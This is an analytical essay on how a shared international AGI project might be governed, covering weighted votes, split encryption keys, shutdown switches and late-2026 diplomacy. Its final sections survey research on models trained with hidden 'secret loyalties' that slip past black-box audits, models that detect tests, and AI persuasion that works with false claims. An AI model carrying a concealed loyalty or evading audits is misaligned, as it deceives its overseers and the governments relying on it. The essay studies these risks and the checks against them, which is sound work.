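The United States can decide any ordinary question alone, because 52 percent is a majority even if every share carries a vote. On those questions the other members' votes can never change the result, as was the case for Luxembourg in the early European Economic Community.

On major decisions, the American position depends on which shares vote. MacAskill says that only countries vote, so shares that companies and individuals buy do not count. He also limits the board to countries with more than 1 percent of the investment. Countries in good standing would get their 10 percent without investing, which suggests that it carries no vote, but the draft treaty simply makes votes proportional to equity. If V is the percentage of equity that carries votes, then

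US share of the votes = 52 ÷ V

This is at least two-thirds whenever V is 78 or less.

| Who votes | Voting equity (V) | US share of votes | What the US still needs to reach two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine founders only | 67 | 77.6% | Nothing |
| Founders and countries in good standing, before any sales | 77 | 67.5% | Nothing |
| Founders and other countries that have bought the whole 23 percent | 90 | 57.8% | 8 more points of equity |
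| Every shareholder | 100 | 52% | 14.7 more points of equity |

If all shares are voted, the nine founders together have 67 percent of the votes, barely above the 66.7 percent needed for a major decision. The United States could then pass one without votes from other shareholders only if all eight other founders agreed. In practice, it could replace a missing founder's votes with those of other shareholders.

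If only the founders vote, the United States can meet the two-thirds requirement alone, so the only real limit on it is the rule that six of the nine founders must agree. It would need five of the other eight, so even with the four other English-speaking founders, it would still need the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany. Any four founders could block a major decision, and the United States could block one alone.

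The voting power calculations used for the Security Council give a rough measure of this rule. Of the 512 possible combinations of the nine founders, 93 (18 percent) can pass a major decision, compared with 2.6 percent for the Security Council. The United States has 25 percent of the power on the Banzhaf index, and each of the other founders has 9.4 percent. These numbers assume that founders vote independently, which is unlikely for close allies.

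The draft treaty leaves out the founders' rule, the protection that matters most to the other founders. The draft requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, so if only founders voted, the United States could make every decision alone, including amendments to the treaty. The omission may be an oversight, since the rule appears in both the plan's summary and its detailed version, but the treaty is what governments would sign.

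The treaty would be interim. Its members would agree on permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. MacAskill took this idea from Intelsat, where the United States gave up some of its control in the later negotiation.

### Switches and split keys

MacAskill adds two safeguards that do not depend on votes, to prevent the United States from seizing the project once it has an AGI. Half the computing would be in the United States and half in other founders' territory. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centers. He does not say whether one founder could use them alone. If it could, each founder would have something close to a veto over the whole project.

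The other safeguard concerns the model weights. The project would encrypt them and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could read them unless six of the nine agreed. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a copy of the plan with notes, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, a method named after the cryptographer Adi Shamir. For a six-of-nine rule, it would work as follows:

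1. The project encrypts the weights with a secret key, which is a large number.
2. It chooses a random curve whose equation has x^5 as its highest power and which passes through the secret number at x = 0.
3. Each founder receives a different point on the curve.
4. Any six points fix the curve exactly and so reveal the key. Five points fit a curve through every possible key, so they reveal nothing.

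The American share counts for no more than New Zealand's in unlocking the model weights. Six founders could unlock them without the United States, and any four could keep them locked. This is the only part of the plan in which the United States has neither a majority nor a veto.

MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept shared switches. As a fallback, he proposes that each founder own a fixed share of the project's chips and be able to destroy that share if it thought others had broken the agreement. A founder could then slow the project but not stop it. The draft treaty includes the division of computing but not the switches or the split weights, so most of the plan's protection against the strongest member has not yet been drafted as legal text.

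### Why give the United States a majority?

MacAskill defends this arrangement on the grounds that the United States has to consent to it. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI and, without an international project, will probably dominate the technology through its government or its companies. He therefore thinks other countries should ask for influence over a few enormously important decisions instead of equal votes, which the United States would never grant. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), this would give them most of the benefits of a shared project while letting the United States run it day to day, with less bureaucracy.

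He also thinks the other founders have bargaining power. They could refuse to supply chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI or bar their citizens from working on it. In return for cooperation, they could offer money, engineers and first claim on scarce chips. He recommends that they form a coalition before talking to Washington. A small country could use this informal influence too. It is strongest before the agreement, because a supplier loses some leverage once the project has the chips it needs.

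Intelsat gives the argument some support. Forethought found that the United States committed itself to sharing the satellite system before consulting other countries and without substantial pressure from them. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries, which it could not win by imposing a system. The United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, which should help the allies. But AI also has more important military uses, which may make the United States less willing to share control.

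The defense depends on what would happen without the project. If the alternative is an American government monopoly, a rule that gives eight other countries a say over deployment is an improvement, even if it is a weak one. If the alternative is several competing companies under ordinary regulation, the project could concentrate power that would otherwise have stayed dispersed, which MacAskill lists among the drawbacks. He has become less sure of the idea since he wrote the plan, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI safe.

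### Other models

MacAskill thinks a project run by the United Nations would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China, but would be less feasible. If the Security Council directed it, any of the five permanent members could block a decision. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, argues that the governments and investors who now hold power would have little reason to support such a project. He adds that international organizations are often too slow to compete at the front of AI development, and that none was running a leading AI project when he wrote.

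Other proposals take CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. Each CERN member has one vote, whatever it pays. A joint AI laboratory that copied this rule would give no state a veto or a majority. But its computers would probably be in one place, as CERN's largest machines are on the French–Swiss border, and the host state could seize them. The United States also seems to have little reason to put its best models under a body in which it had one vote among many.

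The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a company instead of an intergovernmental body. One or more AI companies would sell shares to investors around the world, including foreign governments, perhaps with a 20 percent limit for any one country. Countries could then own part of a rival's AI company instead of racing against it. He expects existing property law, and investors with money at stake, to protect the arrangement better than a new treaty would.

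Bostrom suggests three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, but stresses that the numbers are only illustrations. If a company had 100 shares, 90 with one vote, nine with ten votes and one with 1,000, the single top-class share would carry 1,000 of the 1,180 votes, or 85 percent. A country that bought 20 ordinary shares would own a fifth of the company but have less than 2 percent of the votes. The limit on ownership would therefore do little to restrict control, which would depend on who received the top class. Bostrom wants votes spread widely, but he also suggests giving the top-class shares to "key parties" as founders.

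The host government, probably the United States, could still block the company's product releases or make it stop developing more advanced models. The government would promise not to nationalize the company, and the company would put some of its data centers abroad to make seizure harder. If the host broke its promise, other governments could, as a last resort, seize the machines on their territory. Bostrom admits that shares would go mainly to the rich, but argues that an American national project would be even more unequal because it would exclude about 96 percent of the world's population from ownership and influence.

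An inspectorate like the IAEA would not change who owns AI systems, so no state or company would have to share its model weights. It would have to find out who was training what and whether they were following the rules. MacAskill says his plan is not an "IAEA for AI". The table compares the five models, assuming that a UN project would answer to the Security Council, a laboratory would copy CERN's voting rules, and an inspectorate would copy the IAEA's.

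| Model | Who could block a decision | Who could act alone | Where the machines would stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | The United States, or any four founders on major decisions | The United States, on ordinary decisions | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries |
| UN-led project | Any permanent member of the Security Council | Nobody | Undecided |
| CERN-like laboratory | Usually half the members voting | Nobody, though the host could seize the site | Probably one shared site |
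| IAEA-like inspectorate | Usually half the board members voting | Nobody on findings, but each owner over its own AI | With the companies or governments that own them |
| Open global investment | The host government or the main voting shareholders | Management, within the host country's law | Mostly in the host country, some abroad |

### Governments in late 2026

At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for governments to license the most advanced AI systems. The Council also heard from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. France called the meeting, which was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

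Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing, and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly asked for standards that would let countries compare evidence and check compliance, and for secure channels for sharing information about new threats, according to IT之家's *OpenAI CEO 奥尔特曼联合国演讲*, a Chinese report of his UN speech. These are tasks for an inspectorate or a standards body, and neither man is reported to have asked for a jointly owned AI.

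The United States opposed new global controls on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that concern about control was no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure" (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI (The Korea Times, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). The Council could not set up an inspectorate with binding powers if the United States vetoed it.

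Britain and France supported international rules, and Britain said it would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, but he also promoted open-source models and warned against forming exclusive groups in technology. That warning would seem to apply to a project founded by the United States and eight of its allies and partners.

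The United States has been more willing to deal with China directly. Late in September the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese version of the announcement was nearly identical but said "AI" instead (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). Before travelling to China in November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good testing practices and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

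After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, but the summit produced no major breakthrough and came days after new American limits on China's access to chips (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Trump repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" on the same trip. The US-China dialogue has no votes, staff or inspectors, so there is no organization to capture, but neither government has given up any control over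 its AI.

### What Altman told his staff

In October Altman described three possible ways to develop AI safely in a talk to OpenAI employees. The original report is The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, and The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) and other outlets repeated it. The details come from unnamed people who knew what he had said. According to 龙, in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, a summary in Chinese, the options were:

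- an international body like the IAEA to enforce safety standards, which he favored
- a "Demis plan", named after Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, to merge the leading AI laboratories or pool their results in something like CERN and give new models to cooperating countries
- an "Eliezer plan", named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the first company whose AI could improve itself would deprive all its rivals of computing power

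Altman called the last of these obviously terrible and said he included it only for completeness. He prefers an inspectorate, and in May 2023 he and two other OpenAI leaders had already proposed a body that could inspect AI systems, require audits and track computing and energy use. An inspectorate would also suit OpenAI, because the company would keep its models, whereas the Demis plan would require it to share them. That is a reason not to treat his view as neutral, though it doesn't make the idea wrong.

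He told staff that OpenAI would have to decide within a year which path to support. He also said that the IAEA and CERN options would need large-scale coordination among companies or governments, and that OpenAI could not give ground to its competitors in the meantime.

The companies have started with domestic inspection. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to open a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, which would support independent evaluators working inside each company. They have not agreed whether it should test models itself or hire others. Anthropic has also sent members of Congress a draft bill that would let the US Commerce Department stop the training or use of an AI that could cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia oppose such rules. They argue that the rules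 would burden new developers most and that established companies would capture the regulator.

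## Would any of these safeguards hold for a shared superhuman advisor?

No governments share a superhuman advisor yet, so nobody has tried a weighted vote, a split key or a shared shutdown switch on one. The evidence comes from older organizations and experiments on current AI models, so applying it to a superhuman advisor requires inference.

### Why older limits lasted

Limits on a strong member have survived best when no single decision mattered much, the same governments expected to keep dealing with one another, everyone could see who had decided what, and the strong member benefited from staying in the organization. A shared advisor could weaken each of these conditions.

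The stakes could be far higher than those of a tariff or a satellite contract. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Rose Hadshar (2026) argue that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. They reason that AGI might quickly lead to much more capable systems, and that whoever controlled those could automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm rivals. They call this speculative and say it depends on how fast and for how long AI improves, and on how concentrated that progress is. But governments could act on the possibility without being certain.

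Repeated dealings restrain a strong member only if it expects to need the others later. Suppose cooperation is worth *s* a year to it, and *d* is the chance each year that the arrangement will still matter to it the year after. The expected value of future cooperation is

s × (d + d² + d³ + …) = s × d ÷ (1 − d)

In an invented example with *s* = 10 and *d* = 0.9, future cooperation is worth 90, so the member would not give it up for a one-time gain of 50. If the member thinks AI will soon make its partners unnecessary, *d* might fall to 0.5. Future cooperation would then be worth only 10, and the gain of 50 would become tempting.

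Votes and loans leave records that outsiders can study, but an advisor's work would consist largely of private answers. Governments would want to keep these exchanges private, because a question about a weak currency or a disputed border reveals what worries the government asking it.

The strong member's reasons to stay could also fade. Under Forethought's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", the United States would gain money, engineers and first claim on chips, much of it early on. The best counterargument is that a country that needs new money and chips for every new model has a continuing reason to cooperate. The plan estimates that on present trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and the project would sell shares in stages to pay for successive runs. But the reason to cooperate disappears if the existing model is good enough, or if it can design cheaper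 successors.

### Where one member could take control

One member could take control at several points between training the model and using its answers, often without a vote. The table is based on reasoning about how such a project would work, since there are no cases to draw on.

| Point of control | What a member that held it could do | What the others could see |
|---|---|---|
| Training and standing instructions | Make every answer lean its way | The written rules, but not whether the training followed them |
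| Appointment of operators | Have someone alter the model or copy the weights | The appointees' names |
| Territory where the computers stand | Seize the machines or give the staff legal orders | A seizure, but perhaps not a secret order |
| Queue of questions | Get faster and longer answers than the others | Each member's computing time, if the project publishes it |
| Access to answers | Read what other governments asked and were told | Probably nothing |
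| Testing | Choose the tests and the testers | The results, but not the tests that nobody ran |

Training matters most because it affects every later answer. MacAskill and Hadshar expect the project's governing board to have the final say over the AI's constitution, the written rules for how it should behave, and to settle cases the rules leave unclear. They conclude that the project would by default control its AI and the later systems it builds.

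One commenter on their post asked who would decide the AI's goal, and how anyone could be sure that the AI ended up with that goal rather than another. This is a serious gap in the argument for a shared advisor, because the board would vote on a text but a contractor's engineers would do the training.

The same gap makes the operators attractive targets. *AI Integrity* (2026), which profiles possible attackers on AI systems, rates states as having very high technical ability and few budget limits, and lists recruiting insiders among their methods. An insider who gets caught faces prosecution, while a state faces diplomatic consequences and possibly sanctions, though a permanent member of the Security Council could veto UN sanctions against itself.

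The reported American eavesdropping on ElBaradei when he led the IAEA is a partial precedent for access to the advisor's answers. An operator who could read the advisor's files would learn much more, because governments would bring the advisor their unfinished plans.

### Tilted answers

World Bank staff had to change particular figures to raise China's *Doing Business* ranking, and their colleagues could see them do it, whereas a bias that comes from an AI's training leaves no altered figure to find.

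There is evidence that some models lean toward the outlook of the places that make them. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official UN languages. In a new conversation, each model then rated how favourable its own description was. Chinese models prompted in Chinese described Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favourably than American models prompted in English did, while the American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The study was published in a journal in 2026 (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*). This comparison cannot separate the effect of the maker from that of the language, although the study found differences by region as well as by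 language.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, examined when the leaning appears. They compared seven small models before and after post-training, in which developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a large amount of text. The models read short accounts of incidents, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. After post-training, six of the seven shifted in the direction associated with their maker's country or region. Alibaba's Qwen went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in favour of China.

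If this is right, a member could tilt the advisor by controlling only the last stage of its training. But chance alone would produce a split as lopsided as six to one about one time in eight, and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

The best evidence against a simple link between a model and its home government is in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026). Chupilkin gave four larger commercial models the texts of 5,555 General Assembly resolutions and had them support, oppose or abstain on each. The United States had opposed 2,104 of these resolutions while China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) supported them. GPT-5, from the American company OpenAI, supported 96 percent of those 2,104, while the Chinese model DeepSeek supported only 36 percent.

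Some of this may reflect a tendency to support agreeable wording, since GPT-5 supported 97 percent of all the resolutions and Chupilkin used only ones that had passed. His results still show that we shouldn't infer a model's leanings from its developer's country. But as far as anyone knows, no government has tried to tilt the models on these questions, so the results are weak evidence about what a determined member could achieve.

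Members would probably not notice a bias in the advisor by reading its answers. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports an experiment in which models chose activities for users. How often the biased models picked an activity usually tracked their own stated preference for it better than their estimate of the user's welfare, though Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception in one setting. The study concludes that people who read only the responses are likely to be significantly misled.

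Deliberate bias is a harder problem. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, defines a secret loyalty as an undisclosed tendency to advance a particular actor's interests, and lists hostile states among the possible beneficiaries. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a narrow secret loyalty in small models. Outside testers missed it when they didn't know whom it served, and usually even when they did, but checks of the training data turned up suspicious examples.

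An AI advisor can also become loyal to someone without anyone planning it. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 turned out to be consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. xAI said this was unintended.

The position paper calls the threat addressable partly because a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary, which gives testers something to look for. With a shared advisor, the members are the obvious candidates, so testers can check for loyalty to each one in turn. This helps less if the loyalty is to a person or a company. All these experiments also used current models, whose answers experts can still mostly check, which would not be true of a superhuman advisor.

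### Asking the advisor how to win

A member could also use an honest advisor against the other members. In the disputes over the Security Council and the IAEA, governments needed their own diplomats to work out whom to press and how. A superhuman advisor could do that work, and it might also be better than people at persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test so far, with four experiments and 6,923 participants. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Fifty-six elite debaters, whom the researchers had paid to prepare, moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In another, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared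 with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. An AI held to human speed and message length did no better than the debaters. Participants were about as likely to be persuaded by false claims as by true ones, and could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

These results do not transfer easily to diplomacy. The participants were online volunteers talking to strangers, while an ambassador votes on instructions from a government with settled interests. The effects also faded. AI's effect on opinion shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect on giving had vanished after about four and a half months.

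The study also tested something closer to a diplomat consulting the advisor before a meeting. Forty-three of the debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by only 1 point, which could be chance. So a member may gain little by having the advisor coach its ambassador.

The danger is greater when the AI itself talks to people, and a shared advisor would talk at length every day with every member's officials. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies and states that build persuasive AI could gain power by deciding which positions it will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to it. A small bias in a shared advisor's training could therefore influence officials more than any amount of lobbying.

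An advisor could also help a member buy votes in ways that no experiment has tested. It might work out which government's vote would cost least to win, or which loan would win it with the least publicity. The members could ban requests for this kind of help, but those requests would be hard to tell from ordinary diplomatic questions. A government might ask "What does Indonesia need from these talks?" to prepare for an honest negotiation or to buy Indonesia's vote.

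### Testing each safeguard

Weighted votes would stop small members from redirecting the advisor against the wishes of the largest contributors, but not a member that held a majority. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States could apparently decide alone who gets answers first and who may read them. When the board appoints the people who run the system, control of the vote also gives physical control of the system, because the controlling member can then ask those people for favours without another vote.

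A veto would let one member stop a formal change, such as new training or the release of the model weights. It would not stop changes that nobody put to a vote, and a member could use it to preserve instructions that already favoured that member.

The effect of a veto would also depend on what happened when the members disagreed. If the advisor kept running, the veto would protect whoever benefited from its current settings. If permission to run expired and needed renewal, one member could shut the advisor down by refusing, as the United States did to the WTO's appeal court. Either way, the operators could ignore a veto unless the machines needed current authorization from every member with a veto in order to run.

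Double majorities would prevent one camp from changing the rules by itself. Members could require, for example, a majority of the states that host the computers and a majority of those that don't. A government trying to buy a decision would then need votes in both groups, though the advisor's help might make those votes easier to find. The engineers could still fail to follow the approved rules, so their appointment would need a double majority too.

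Independent staff could refuse improper orders and report them, as World Bank employees eventually did over *Doing Business*. Staff can do less if the host government can arrest them, or if very few of them understand the system. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* points out that AI models increasingly automate the development of their successors, so fewer people might be able to notice a problem with an advisor. Staff independence physically protects the advisor only if the staff control the passwords. The project could require two people of different nationalities to approve each change to the model, which would make secret changes harder but would not stop two people who agreed to cheat.

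Splitting the encrypted weights comes closest to making the vote a physical act. A government that raided a data center while the model was switched off would get nothing useful.

But ordinary computers cannot run the model while its weights are locked. Once the founders unlock them, the host has a usable copy on its territory, and the other founders cannot take it back by withdrawing their consent. The contractor that trained the model would also have held the complete weights before the split. Specially designed chips might hide the weights from the operators, but the members would then have to trust the chipmaker. MacAskill proposes the split only "if technically feasible", and it would not affect any bias already in the model.

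Shared shutdown switches would stop a member from running the project's computers against the others' wishes, provided the switches still worked. They could not stop a copy of the weights from running somewhere else. The United States could disconnect the switches on its own soil before acting against the other founders, who could then be confident of shutting down only the computers on their own territory. Engineers would install the switches before any vote, so each founder would need its own engineers to inspect them regularly. A government that had come to depend on the advisor might also give in to a partner that threatened to turn it off.

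### What defenders can reply

For some purposes, members need only the power to refuse. If they mainly want to prevent anyone from using the advisor to plan an attack, they could require several governments to consent before it answers anything. Locking the model with a key split among governments would be a stronger barrier than a Security Council veto, because a government could not run the model without the parts of the key that others hold. This is a good argument for an advisor that members consult rarely and together. The lock would fail if anyone already had an unlocked copy, and requiring joint consent would be unworkable for daily advice.

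Members could also check the advisor by each running their own copy and asking every copy the same question. A difference between the answers might show that someone had altered one copy's instructions. Models choose their words partly at random, so the members would first have to fix the settings that control this. But copies of one model share any bias from its training, so comparing them would not reveal it. Separate copies would also make it easier for a member to leave the organization, because it could keep using the advisor.

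Models from different makers would be less likely to have the same bias. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* advises governments to buy AI from several suppliers and to get their testing tools from someone other than the maker of the system being tested. MacAskill's plan would work against this variety, because members would promise not to train leading models outside the project without its approval. Comparing models also has limits. In Chupilkin's results, the three American models tended to disagree with Washington, so agreement among models does not prove that they are neutral. When DeepSeek differed from them, the comparison did not show which model was wrong.

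A more promising check is for a member to ask an AI the same question twice, with the countries' names exchanged. This would supply the comparison that researchers on the IMF lack. Bladon and Bent put countries in both roles in this way. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) also swapped the labels on rival national accounts of historical events. They found that the models' judgements were sensitive to the labels, and that instructing a model to be unbiased had little effect.

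The name-swapping test does not require anyone to know the right answer, so it could work even on an advisor that no expert could second-guess. But real disputes are easy to recognize from their details, so changing the names may not disguise them. Models can also sometimes detect a test, and a narrow loyalty might stay hidden. Members would need to run the test often, on real questions, and with testers whom no single member had chosen.

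Finally, a flawed joint body might still be safer than control by one state. MacAskill and Hadshar illustrate this with an invented figure. If the leader of a democratic country has a 20 percent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and *n* leaders would have to agree, the risk is

0.2ⁿ

If each of four countries' leaders has a 20 percent chance of turning authoritarian, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.16 percent. If instead one leader turning authoritarian gives each of the other three a 50 percent chance of doing the same, the risk is 0.2 × 0.5³, or 2.5 percent. That is about 16 times higher but still far below the 20 percent risk for a single leader.

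The voting rules affect this figure more than the number of members does. On any question that the United States could decide alone, *n* is 1 and the risk stays at 20 percent, however many members the organization has. Another commenter on the post argued that governance should be able to survive many failures at once, especially linked ones. A shared advisor could link failures, because if one government tilted the advice that all the leaders relied on, their judgements would no longer be independent. Adding members would then do much less to reduce the risk.
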